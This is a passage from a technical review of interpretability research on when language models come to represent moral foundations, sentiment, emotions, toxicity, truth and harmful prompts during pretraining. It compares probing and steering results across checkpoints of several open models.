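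An abrupt change could still have happened before step 1,000. The early-training release of OLMo-2 1B has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so nobody can check this on that model.

### Whether the model reads context

The transfer test gives much better evidence of moral learning than the onsets do. Probes of the finished model averaged 84.8% on this test, compared with 59.8% for word counts, and scored between 80% and 91% on each of the four constructions. During early training, accuracy rose mainly between steps 2,000 and 9,000 and then held steady, at 83% by step 36,000. The moral contrast became easiest to read at layers 8 to 10.

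On this curve, transfer accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000, two checkpoints before the ordinary probe's onset on the same sentences. Transfer should be the harder test, so it probably came first because the onset is based on the average over all 16 layers, many of which carry little information about context. In the finished model, the best layer reached 85.8% on familiar constructions, while the average over layers had levelled off at 77% early in training. Moral meaning from context therefore appeared at about 6 billion or about 10 billion tokens, depending on how one treats the layers.

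Grammar's onset might also come earlier if it were measured at the best layer. A fair comparison would need a transfer test for grammar as well. The existing grammar pairs contain several types of error, so a researcher could train a probe on sentences with words in the wrong order and test it on sentences with a verb that doesn't agree with its subject.

The four constructions in the transfer test share almost none of their contrasting words, but "protect" appears on the moral side of both the motive pairs and the role pairs. This is a small weakness, since a few such overlaps can't account for a 25-point gap over word counts. The more serious doubt is still that the probe may be generalising from unpleasant words to other unpleasant words.

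### Six moral foundations

The six themes in the moral dataset come from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham proposed to explain where moral judgments come from and why they differ between people. According to the theory, moral judgment is based on several innate concerns, called foundations, each with a virtue and a violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Its proponents later added liberty and oppression as a sixth pair.

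The theory also sorts the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and Reblitz-Richardson counts liberty with them. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that most moral judgments are based on a perception that someone is harming someone else.

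Reblitz-Richardson tested whether models learn some moral foundations before others, such as care before loyalty, by training a separate probe for each foundation at every checkpoint. Each foundation has only eight test pairs, so the results are easiest to read as the number of correct answers out of 16 at the best-performing layer.

| Foundation | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
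| Authority | 11 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Liberty | 11 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Care | 11 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Fairness | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Sanctity | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Loyalty | 10 | 10 | 15 | 16 |

The data don't establish an order among the six foundations, although authority seems to come first and loyalty last. Choosing the best of 16 layers inflates every score, which is why even the untrained network gets 10 to 12 out of 16 right. A perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. The gap between authority and loyalty at step 1,000 is the largest of 15 pairwise comparisons, all from one seed. Reblitz-Richardson treats the differences as noise and concludes only that the probes for all six foundations had reached a perfect score by step 3,000.

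### The angles between foundations

High accuracy on all six foundations could mean that the model has six distinct representations, or that it has one general signal for moral content that serves all six probes. In a companion study from August 2026, Reblitz-Richardson tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing the probes themselves. Each probe's list of weights, w, points in the direction that best separates that foundation's moral sentences from its neutral ones. After scaling each w to length 1, one can take the cosine of the angle between every two foundations and average over the 15 pairs:

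c̄ = (1/15) · Σ wᵢ·wⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

c̄ would be 1 if all six probes pointed the same way and close to 0 if they had nothing in common, because random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson calls the range in between "integration", meaning that the foundations are distinct but share a component.

| Step | Mean cosine | Equivalent angle | Mean accuracy |
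|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 87° | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 80° | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 72° | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 70° | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 73° | 96–98% |

(Cosines are averages over layers 6 to 15.)

The probe directions start almost perpendicular, move closer together during the first 5,000 steps and then drift slightly apart. Even at their closest they are about 70° apart, so the probes share a modest component but do not all use one general signal.

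Reblitz-Richardson concludes from these figures that the model establishes the relations between moral concepts before it finishes learning to detect each one. However, the lead is very small, and the two measures mostly rise together. By step 1,000, the mean cosine had made 43% of its rise and accuracy 48%. By step 2,000, the figures were 89% and 78%.

Some of the rise in the cosine from 0.06 to 0.34 could reflect better measurement. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so its direction is partly noise, which pulls the cosine between two directions towards zero. At step 0, where the probes perform at chance, the directions are nearly all noise. As the probes improve, their directions become better estimates and any overlap becomes easier to see. Reblitz-Richardson tested the directions' stability by resampling the training pairs and found an average cosine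 of about 0.8 between the resampled and original directions in these layers. That test used the finished model, not the early checkpoints where noise matters most.

The later decline from 0.34 to 0.29 is harder to explain this way, because accuracy was steady throughout. But the random seed can also change the result. When Reblitz-Richardson ran an earlier version of the analysis in batches without fixing the seed, the mean cosine switched between about 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at every 5,000th step. The pattern vanished once the seed was fixed. Those swings were about twice as large as the decline that the study now interprets as foundations growing more distinct.

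The foundations don't detectably fall into the two groups that the theory predicts. In the finished model, care and sanctity ended up in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, although the theory puts them in different groups. In the last layer, the closest pairs were loyalty with authority (0.42) and liberty with authority (0.39). But the formal test was too weak to settle this, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. The actual values were never below 0.40.

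The foundation directions do work on text of a very different style. Reblitz-Richardson had a language model write 300 short dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. For every foundation, the probe's direction ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in over 95% of cases. The probes still classified the texts poorly, with authority and loyalty close to chance, because the scores had all shifted while the boundary stayed fixed. Onsets also depend on a fixed boundary, so they could be dated too late for a distinction that the model already orders correctly.

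The study also measured how much of a dilemma's direction comes from the two foundations in conflict. On average, 12% of the direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by those two foundations' directions, compared with 4% for planes spanned by two unrelated foundations. The overlap is greater than chance, but most of the difference between a dilemma and neutral text comes from something else, perhaps narrative style or the sense of a hard choice.

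### Moral or merely emotional

The component shared by the six foundations could reflect anything that sets all the moral sentences apart from all the neutral ones, even if it isn't moral. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), using the same number of training pairs and neutral sentences matched in the same way. The probes for these concepts were just as accurate, reaching 100% at their best layers, but the mean cosine between their directions was 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral foundations.

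The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects how much the probe directions overlap. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one common set of 40 neutral sentences, the mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. All the directions overlap in that design because every probe can partly succeed by detecting the common neutral set. Matching each sentence with its own neutral counterpart removes most of this effect.

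The comparison rules out the explanation that any six probes built this way would overlap, but it doesn't show that the overlap is about morality. Tense, topic and formality have little to do with one another, so there is no reason to expect their directions to share anything. Care, fairness and loyalty are all topics people have strong feelings about, which could explain the overlap. A better control would use six related non-moral concepts, such as grief, illness, triumph, danger, reunion and loss.

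Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this gap and proposes testing emotionally positive and negative sentences without moral content, each paired with a neutral sentence. If the directions for emotional content overlapped with the moral ones as much as the moral ones overlap with each other, the shared component would be emotional charge. The existing comparison includes sentiment as one of its six concepts, but one emotional concept isn't enough to show what several would have in common.

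Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) come closest to this test in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They studied 14 fully trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using pairs of short phrases with a better and a worse version, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. The difference within each pair was moral or concerned prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. Another set described good and bad things or situations where nobody's conduct was in question. Five annotators who didn't know the purpose of the pairs rated 242 of them, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed.

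Liga and colleagues studied attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the model as it processed the other version, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They found ten heads in each model that strongly influence moral answers. The same heads accounted for an equal share of the effect for other kinds of judgment. When the prompt ended in "is morally", the ratio of their share for moral pairs to their share for other standards was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90.

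The heads were not specific to judging conduct. In 58 pairs where something good or bad happens to a person, they carried as large a share as in the pairs about prudence or manners, as long as the prompt didn't include "morally". Their share was lower for pairs about things. These heads seem to respond to whether something is good or bad, especially for a person.

The models did have some information about morality specifically. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard in 81% to 92% of cases. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction that carries this information weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less. These results are compatible with a moral direction in the activations, like the ones Reblitz-Richardson found, but most of the computation that produces a moral answer also produces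 answers about rudeness and bad luck.

A model may first learn a general distinction between good and bad, and only later separate moral wrongs from other bad things, but nobody has tested this. A moral probe trained against neutral sentences would already succeed at the first stage, so it would not show when the second began. Running the pairs from Liga and colleagues on a series of checkpoints could show whether moral and non-moral evaluation appear together.

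### Replications

The estimates of when moral distinctions appear come from one author and one family of models. In finished models from that family, Reblitz-Richardson found mean cosines between 0.19 and 0.24 for OLMo-2 7B, and between 0.22 and 0.29 for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model from Ai2. Both ranges are close to the values for OLMo-2 1B.

The foundation directions also don't depend entirely on the author's own sentences. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated them for OLMo-2 7B from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and tested for research on people. For every foundation, the new direction had a positive cosine with the old one. The cosines were low, from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty, but each new direction came from only five vignettes.

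Evidence that the larger model, OLMo-2 7B, uses these directions is preliminary. Adding a foundation's direction to its activations moved its continuations towards that foundation, and stronger interventions had larger effects. Reblitz-Richardson didn't compare this with the effect of adding a random direction, and the largest effects came from interventions far outside the model's normal range.

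Far fewer results track moral distinctions over the course of training. In OLMoE, *Output Dilution* reports an accuracy of 92.1% for moral against neutral sentences at the earliest public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, and between 92% and 94% afterwards. This agrees with the smaller model, whose moral probe had levelled off well before 20 billion tokens, but the first checkpoint is too late to show when the distinction appeared. OLMo-3 7B has a checkpoint at step 0, but the 20 checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson probed are on average more than 70,000 steps apart, or about 300 billion tokens. Running the context pairs on OLMo-3 7B's checkpoints would help show whether the plateau of 77% reflects the size of the model or the method, but Reblitz-Richardson hasn't done this.

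Independent groups have so far confirmed only what finished models contain. Yu and colleagues studied seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each before and after instruction tuning. They found separate directions for five moral foundations, using breaches of social convention as a comparison. They conclude that this structure comes from pretraining, since the base models already have it. They didn't examine earlier checkpoints, so their results don't show the order in which these distinctions appear.

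Replicating the first study on another model family would take little work. All its experiments took about six hours of computing on one laptop, and the code and sentence pairs are public. Pythia-1B would be a good candidate because it is about the same size as OLMo-2 1B and was trained with the same number of tokens per step, but on different data. It also has ten checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, the interval in which the moral-word probe on OLMo-2 1B went from near chance to its onset.

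## When sentiment and emotion appear

A moral probe can score well partly by detecting unpleasantness, so it matters when a model learns to separate pleasant from unpleasant text. In OLMo-2 1B, the sentiment probe reached onset at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens. Specific emotions seem to come much later. In the main study that follows them through pretraining, steering a model towards anger starts to work only about 68% of the way through training. But probing and steering measure different things, and much of the gap probably comes from the steering method.

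### One direction for sentiment

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, traces this line of research to a recurrent network that Radford and others trained in 2017. The network learned only to predict the next byte of text, yet one of its units, known as the "sentiment neuron", came to track sentiment and influence the network's output.

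Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found something similar in finished GPT-2 and Pythia models, except that sentiment lay along a direction involving many numbers instead of in one unit. They put adjectives into a fixed sentence, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and recorded the activation at the adjective. With 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, this gave them 60 vectors for each layer. They then used K-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into groups without seeing any labels:

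1. Choose two starting centres, c₀ and c₁.
2. Assign each vector to the nearer centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeat from step 2 until the groups stop changing.

The sentiment direction is d = c₁ − c₀, and the sentiment score of any other activation a is a·d/‖d‖.

The algorithm received no labels, but the researchers had chosen adjectives that differed in sentiment, which made the contrast easy to find. Tests on other text are more informative. In ordinary web text, the tokens with the most extreme scores matched GPT-4's positive or negative labels 78% of the time. Scores along the direction also depended on context. In sentences such as "Don't doubt it", the score of "doubt" changed from negative in GPT-2's first layer to positive by the tenth in 96% of 27 examples.

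Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model uses the direction by swapping only the part of the activation along it between paired positive and negative texts. In Pythia-1.4B, this reversed the model's answer for 73% of the template sentences but only 15% of phrases from real film reviews. A direction they trained specifically to change the model's answers raised these rates to 100% and 54%. The direction found from the 60 adjectives is therefore a rough version of the one the model uses.

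Removing the sentiment direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on the reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must be storing the sentiment of the preceding words there. This takes more than a good vector for each adjective, and a model might learn to do it later than it learns those vectors. Tigges and colleagues examined only fully trained models, so they couldn't test this.

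### Valence before any layer runs

Psychologists describe feelings with two main scales. Valence is how positive or negative a feeling is, and arousal is how agitated or calm it is. Rage and terror are high in arousal, while serenity and gloom are low.

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, looked for both scales in six of Google's Gemma 2 models, which come in three sizes, each as a base model and an instruction-tuned one. The method comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and others. It uses 205,200 short stories that Claude wrote about 171 emotions, with instructions not to name the emotion. For each emotion e, Hollowell calculated

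v_e = average activation in stories about e − average activation in all stories

and then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the 171 resulting vectors differ most, called the first component, then the next strongest, and so on. If the first component orders emotions in the same way as people's valence ratings, the model's strongest contrast between emotions is between pleasant and unpleasant ones. Ratings were available for 45 of the emotions.

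The same calculation works on a model's input embeddings, before any layer runs. In all six models, the first component's correlation with valence was 0.48 to 0.51 in the embeddings and 0.71 to 0.78 about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Squaring these correlations shows that the component accounts for about a quarter of the variation in valence ratings in the embeddings and half to 60% in the later layer. Hollowell compared arousal with the second component and found weaker correlations, 0.13 to 0.18 in the embeddings, which is too low to distinguish from chance, and 0.36 to 0.67 in the later layer.

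If the neutral directions stay in, the correlation with valence in the four smaller models falls to between 0.03 and 0.07. Those directions probably reflect word frequency, length and formatting. Valence is present in these tables, but other differences between tokens are stronger. In the two largest models, the correlation is 0.38 even when the neutral directions stay in.

Individual words carry much of the emotional signal in the stories. Hollowell built a profile of each emotion from word counts in half of the story topics and compared it with profiles from the other half. The closest match among the 171 emotions was the same emotion about 88% of the time. A model could therefore separate many emotions in these stories without understanding who did what to whom.

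In the earlier study, the September 2026 replication, Hollowell tracked both scales through every layer of Gemma 2 27B. This is a base model, so instruction tuning can't explain the result.

| Part of the model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Layers 0–11 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Layers 12–21 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Layers 22–26 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
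| Layers 27–34 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Layers 35–40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Layers 41–45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

(Figures for layers are averages. Those for arousal in the early layers ignore the sign, which changes from layer to layer.)

Valence stays at about its embedding level for the first 22 layers and then rises quickly, while arousal is barely detectable until layer 27. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it matches the second component only in later layers, and only when the analysis includes all 171 emotions rather than just the 45 with ratings.

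### Depth is not training time

The table's rows are parts of one finished model, so they can't show whether the model learned valence before arousal. Even the valence in the embedding table is learned during training, since the embedding table starts out random.

The layers where valence is strongest also differ between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to two finished, instruction-tuned models. In Apertus-8B, valence was nearly absent from the first component for the first half of the network, then its correlation with that component rose past 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, valence was strong in early layers and then faded. The overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed as it faded, so the model probably still held the valence information, but no longer along the first component. The correlation for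 arousal depended on the test stories, reaching 0.45 on those Gemma had written but never exceeding 0.21 on those from Apertus.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also found differences between models. The layout of emotions matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, but in only 17 of Mistral-7B's 32.

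Hollowell cites earlier research that found valence, but not arousal, among the strongest components of static word vectors. If a language model's embedding table learns strong components first, as word2vec does, valence should appear there before arousal. Testing this prediction would require a model with public checkpoints, such as Pythia.

### Steering six emotions in CrystalCoder

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, followed emotions through training itself. They later published the work as *Linear Steerability in Language Models*. Their main model was CrystalCoder, and the emotions were anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. At each checkpoint, they went through these steps:

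1. They fine-tuned the checkpoint briefly on dialogues, so that it would reply to a user.
2. They gave it pairs of prompts. One described a situation that would cause anger, for example, and ended by asking for the intensity of the anger. The other did the same for a different emotion. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt.
3. They subtracted the second activation in each pair from the first, normalised the differences and took their first principal component, v.
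4. They added the vector to the model's top ten layers as it wrote a reply, h ← h + c·v, with c = 40.
5. They asked ChatGPT to rate the intensity of the emotion in the reply.

Steering towards anger had little effect until about 68% of training, when the effect rose sharply, although the model could already write angry text when prompted. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded only weakly. Their results were inconclusive even at the last checkpoint, so it isn't clear when they became steerable. The paper doesn't place happiness in either group. Happiness would be a useful comparison because it is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six, so valence alone should separate it from most of the others.

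She and colleagues also measured how closely the activations for new prompts (h) lined up with the vector (v), using the product h·v. For anger, this score looked like noise in every layer until 48% of the way through training, and passed 0.8 in the upper layers after 68%. They conclude that a model can represent an emotion well before anyone can steer it, because steering also requires the emotion to be linearly separable from others.

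Steering CrystalCoder towards anger began to work at the 68% checkpoint, which falls somewhere between about 630 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on which part of pretraining the percentages cover. The model trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens in all, and 68% of that is roughly 950 billion. But She and colleagues describe checkpoints 15,000 steps apart and list them at intervals of about 7%, which implies a run of about 214,000 steps, or 927 billion tokens at the batch size they give. The percentages may therefore cover only part of pretraining.

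### Whether these dates reflect the model or the method

Even the low end of that range is about 150 times as late as the sentiment probe's onset. Emotion may appear later partly because telling anger from fear is harder than telling "excellent" from "terrible", and several features of the method could also delay the measured onset.

Fine-tuning may have affected the results, although the experiment couldn't do without it. When the researchers insulted the base model, it continued with an announcement of a band's new album, while the fine-tuned version thanked the user for the compliment. The tuning hardly changed the model's knowledge, since accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rose by at most 2.7 percentage points at any checkpoint. But it trained every checkpoint on assistant-style dialogue, so a steering vector for anger has to overcome any politeness the model learned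 there. The amount of tuning is also uncertain. The paper reports using a tenth of the dialogue dataset, which is about 46 million tokens, but the listed training settings cover only about 0.5 million.

The choice of vector may matter more. The first principal component is the direction along which the differences vary most, which isn't always the direction they share. Suppose every anger prompt shifts the activations slightly in the same direction, but the prompts also vary greatly in length. The first component could then reflect length, while an average of the differences would still recover anger. At early checkpoints, the first component accounted for about as much variation as each of the next few, so it was probably mostly noise. She and colleagues report that average differences can produce similar alignment scores, but they leave comparing the two kinds of vector for steering to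 future work.

The steering strength could also affect how early in training steering seems to work. The study gives a strength of 40 for all experiments, but its discussion of limitations says that about 10 worked best for Crystal models and about 3 for Amber. In the finished chat model, adding the happiness vector at a strength of 40 to the top five or seven layers barely changed a reply. Adding it to 11 layers made the reply exuberant, and adding it to 15 layers at a strength of 60 produced repetitive gibberish. An early checkpoint might therefore seem impossible to steer because 40 was too weak or too strong for it.

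A fixed strength also has the scale problem that distorted critical noise, because the same vector changes a checkpoint's activations less when they are larger. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that activation sizes vary substantially over pretraining, so they set the strength as a fraction of each checkpoint's typical activation size. The alignment score h·v has a similar weakness, since it can rise simply because activations grow.

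ChatGPT's ratings may favour late checkpoints too. Each rating prompt included a steered reply from the finished chat model as an example of a 10, so similar replies had an advantage. This can't account for the whole delay, because ChatGPT recognised anger in earlier checkpoints when the prompt had called for it. She and colleagues also found a delay in an experiment that didn't use a judge. They built vectors from correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. These vectors lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it only late in training. But the experiment used the same kind of vector, so it doesn't rule out the first component as the cause.

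Some evidence favours a real change in the model. Alignment scores rose with all five random seeds, and Amber showed a similar pattern. Each emotion's vector also changed direction abruptly near the point where steering began to work, which was earlier for some emotions than others. But all these measurements rely on the same vectors. If the first component switched from tracking something like length to tracking anger, the alignment score, the direction and the steering effect would all change together, even if the model had represented anger long before.

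Persona vectors steer OLMo-3 7B after about 13 billion tokens, which also suggests that the method matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used average differences and did not fine-tune the checkpoints. A malicious character differs from an angry reply, and the two models trained on different data, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 50 times or more. Running the persona method on CrystalCoder's checkpoints with prompts about anger would test this directly.

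The order in which the emotions appear is also open to doubt. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering success varies with the prompt template, dataset and layer as well as the concept, and that vectors work better when the two sets of activations behind them are further apart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better with datasets whose individual activation differences point in similar directions, and that the vectors from these datasets stabilize with fewer examples. Situations that cause anger may resemble each other more than those that cause sadness or surprise. If so, with the same number of prompts for each emotion, the vector for anger would become usable first even if the model had learned all six emotions at the same time. Repeating the study with several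 independent sets of situations for each emotion would show whether anger and fear still come first.

### Dating emotions with probes

Nobody appears to have trained probes across checkpoints to find when models learn valence, arousal or individual emotions. The alignment scores from She and colleagues come closest, but they measure agreement with a vector that may be poor, and they have no lexical baseline.

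Probing studies have measured only when general sentiment appears, and their results suggest that it develops in more than one stage. In the BERT checkpoints that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied, the small late gain in sentiment scores came around the time that sentiment information moved towards the higher layers. With further pretraining of BERT, a probe trained on film reviews improved more on tweets than on film reviews. The researchers suggest that the later gains come from better use of long-range context. This would be consistent with a model learning pleasant and unpleasant words first, and only later learning how a word such as "never" changes their meaning.

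Researchers could test this on Pythia with existing materials. Hollowell's embedding analysis doesn't require running the model, so they could repeat it on the embedding table from each of the 154 checkpoints to see when valence appears. They could then use the negated sentences from Tigges and colleagues to see when the later layers begin to reverse the sentiment of a word like "doubt".

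## When harm, toxicity and truth become readable

A linear probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in a network whose weights are still random. It can't separate true statements from false ones at that stage, and in Pythia-6.9B this distinction becomes readable only over tens of billions of training tokens. Much of the difference comes from the test material, because harmful and harmless prompts tend to differ in vocabulary and format, whereas a true statement can differ from a false one in a single name.

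### Five datasets and 360 checkpoints

The first large study of such distinctions across pretraining came from Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They trained a probe on each of the 32 layers of all 360 Amber checkpoints, using the activation at the last token of each text. They covered five aspects of what they call trustworthiness:

- Reliability: questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, each joined to a true or a false answer.
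- Toxicity: benign and implicitly hateful statements about 13 minority groups, from a dataset called ToxiGen.
- Privacy: situations that do or don't violate someone's privacy, many of them written and checked by GPT-4.
- Fairness: sentences with and without stereotypes about race, religion, profession or gender, from a dataset called StereoSet.
- Robustness: sentences from film reviews, with and without random changes between capital and small letters.

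For all five, accuracy rose over the early checkpoints and then fluctuated for the rest of the run. It was highest in the middle layers, around layer 18. The first 60 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an earlier Ai2 model, showed a similar pattern.

Qian and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves without defining an onset, and they describe the timing only as "early". Their close-up of the early period covers 80 checkpoints, or about 280 billion tokens. Amber's first checkpoint comes after about 3.5 billion tokens, and the moral-word probe on OLMo-2 1B had passed its threshold within that many tokens. The study therefore shows that the five distinctions are readable fairly early, but not which came first.

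It also has no baseline for how well a probe could score from words alone, and some of the datasets offer easy cues. Odd capital letters break a word into unusual tokens, so the robustness probe can detect them without using meaning. In TruthfulQA, the true answer is often a denial, so a probe could score well by detecting negation. For example, the correct answer to what would happen if a penny dropped from the Empire State Building hit you is that it wouldn't injure you.

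Evidence from a trained model suggests that toxicity probes rely on vocabulary too. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a small set of early-layer features that respond to particular words. Two features nearly determined the result. The predicted score shifted by over 17 points when either was active and changed sign when both were absent. ToxiGen is a harder case because its hateful statements are implicit, but measuring how much harder requires a word-counting baseline, which is missing.

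*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models about the size of OLMo-1B separated toxic from non-toxic text better if their pretraining data included toxic material. We would expect this if models learn a distinction from how consistently it appears in their data. Filtering out toxic text may therefore delay or weaken the distinction.

### Fitting and compression

Qian and colleagues also measured how much a layer's activations reveal about the input and about the label. Let X be the first layer's activations, T the activations of a later layer, and Y the labels, such as "toxic" and "benign". The mutual information between T and X is

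I(T, X) = ∫∫ p(t, x) · log [ p(t, x) / (p(t)p(x)) ] dt dx

I(T, X) is zero if T and X are independent, and it grows as one becomes more useful for predicting the other. I(T, Y) measures the same relationship between T and the labels, Y.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of numbers, so the researchers used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It compares every pair of sentences and is high when sentences that are similar in T are also similar in X. They found two phases:

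1. In the short first phase, called fitting, I(T, X) and I(T, Y) both rise. The random network passes on little usable information, and training improves this for the input and the label alike.
2. In the much longer second phase, called compression, I(T, X) falls while I(T, Y) continues to rise. The later layers lose detail about the input but keep more of what separates the two classes.

I(T, X) only fell across the public checkpoints, so the first phase was missing. Because earlier work on other networks had led the researchers to expect an initial rise, they reran the start of training from random weights with extra checkpoints, and found the rise there. The switch between phases therefore probably came within Amber's first 3.5 billion tokens.

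This timing is weak evidence about the order in which a model learns distinctions, because the same two phases appeared for all five datasets, including the one about capital letters. HSIC may also have the scale problem that distorted critical noise, because its similarity function, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), depends on the size of the activations.

Qian and colleagues took a truth direction from checkpoint 179, halfway through pretraining, and used it to steer AmberChat, the instruction-tuned version. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% when they used a direction from AmberChat itself. Steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 36.6% to 33.6%. Pretraining had produced a direction as useful as AmberChat's own by about 630 billion tokens, but the main experiments used only this checkpoint, so they can't establish when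 such a direction first appeared.

### Harmful prompts and an untrained network

In 2026, two researchers looked more closely at harm, in an exploratory study of 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. All but three came from base training. They used seven kinds of harmful prompt from a dataset called BeaverTails: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each kind of harm, they used the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15 as a direction, and scored new prompts along it. They then measured how well the scores separated the two classes:

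AUROC = P(a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one)

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is 0.5 when the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones no better than chance, and 1 when every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where a probe places its boundary, so it doesn't change if all the scores shift by the same amount.

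On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, AUROC was about 0.9 even with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about crime, so the researchers suspected that the directions reflected the wording of the prompts. They then ran a series of harder tests.

| Test prompts | AUROC at the start of training |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same datasets | About 0.9 |
| The same prompts, rewritten in different words | 0.6 to 0.8 for some kinds of harm, still near the maximum for violence and privacy |
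| Harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | Unexpectedly high at some early checkpoints |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same structure | Near chance |
| The same, with the harmless versions paraphrased | High again at some early checkpoints |

For the second test, a language model rewrote each prompt while avoiding the vocabulary of the training set. This removed many word cues but left differences in form. The third test ruled out simple overlap between training and test prompts, but the early scores stayed high. Only the fourth test solved the problem, by replacing the harmful content of a prompt and keeping the rest. For example, "Write a guide to building a bomb" might become "Write a guide to building a birdhouse". On this test, AUROC started near chance and rose fairly steadily over training.

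In the last row, paraphrasing the harmless prompts changed their sentence structure but not their meaning, and the irregular early scores returned. The directions must therefore have been responding partly to form, such as phrasing or punctuation.

Only the matched-structure curve could show when the model learned anything about harm, and even it doesn't establish that the model recognises a harmful request. "Bomb" and "birdhouse" are different words, so a model that has learned to place "bomb" near "weapon" could separate the two prompts without using any information about what the user wants. A stricter test would compare asking how to get into a stranger's email account with asking how to get into one's own, because nearly all the words are the same.

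The researchers also repeated the calculation 20 times with random labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but individual runs varied much more at later checkpoints than at early ones. Training organises the activations into clearer groups, so a random split is more likely to line up with one of them by accident. A single high score from a late checkpoint is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from an early one.

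### Seven kinds of harm

The relations between the seven kinds of harm settled very early. The researchers calculated the cosine between each kind's direction and a general harm direction based on all seven. These cosines changed sharply between step 0 and about step 1,000 (4.2 billion tokens), then stayed almost flat for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime were close to the general direction, as drug abuse and financial crime often were. Discrimination was further away, hate speech was further still, and privacy was the clear outlier.

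Some of the grouping seen at step 1,000 was already visible with random weights, so it must come partly from the prompts and doesn't show that the model had learned how crimes relate to one another. Privacy was also one of the two kinds of harm that remained easy to detect in the untrained network after rewriting. This suggests that privacy prompts have some distinctive form, which could explain privacy's distance from the other kinds of harm.

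The design also inflates the overlap, because all the directions use harmless prompts from the same fixed Alpaca set. In Reblitz-Richardson's test, sharing a neutral set also inflated the overlap between unrelated concepts.

The average activations for the seven kinds of harm also moved in bursts at the same few checkpoints, and the average for harmless prompts moved with them. Within each class, the variance of the activations fell by several orders of magnitude. Most of the change in the harm directions was therefore part of a general reorganisation of the model's activations, which makes it hard to say when harm in particular became readable.

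### When a harm direction becomes usable

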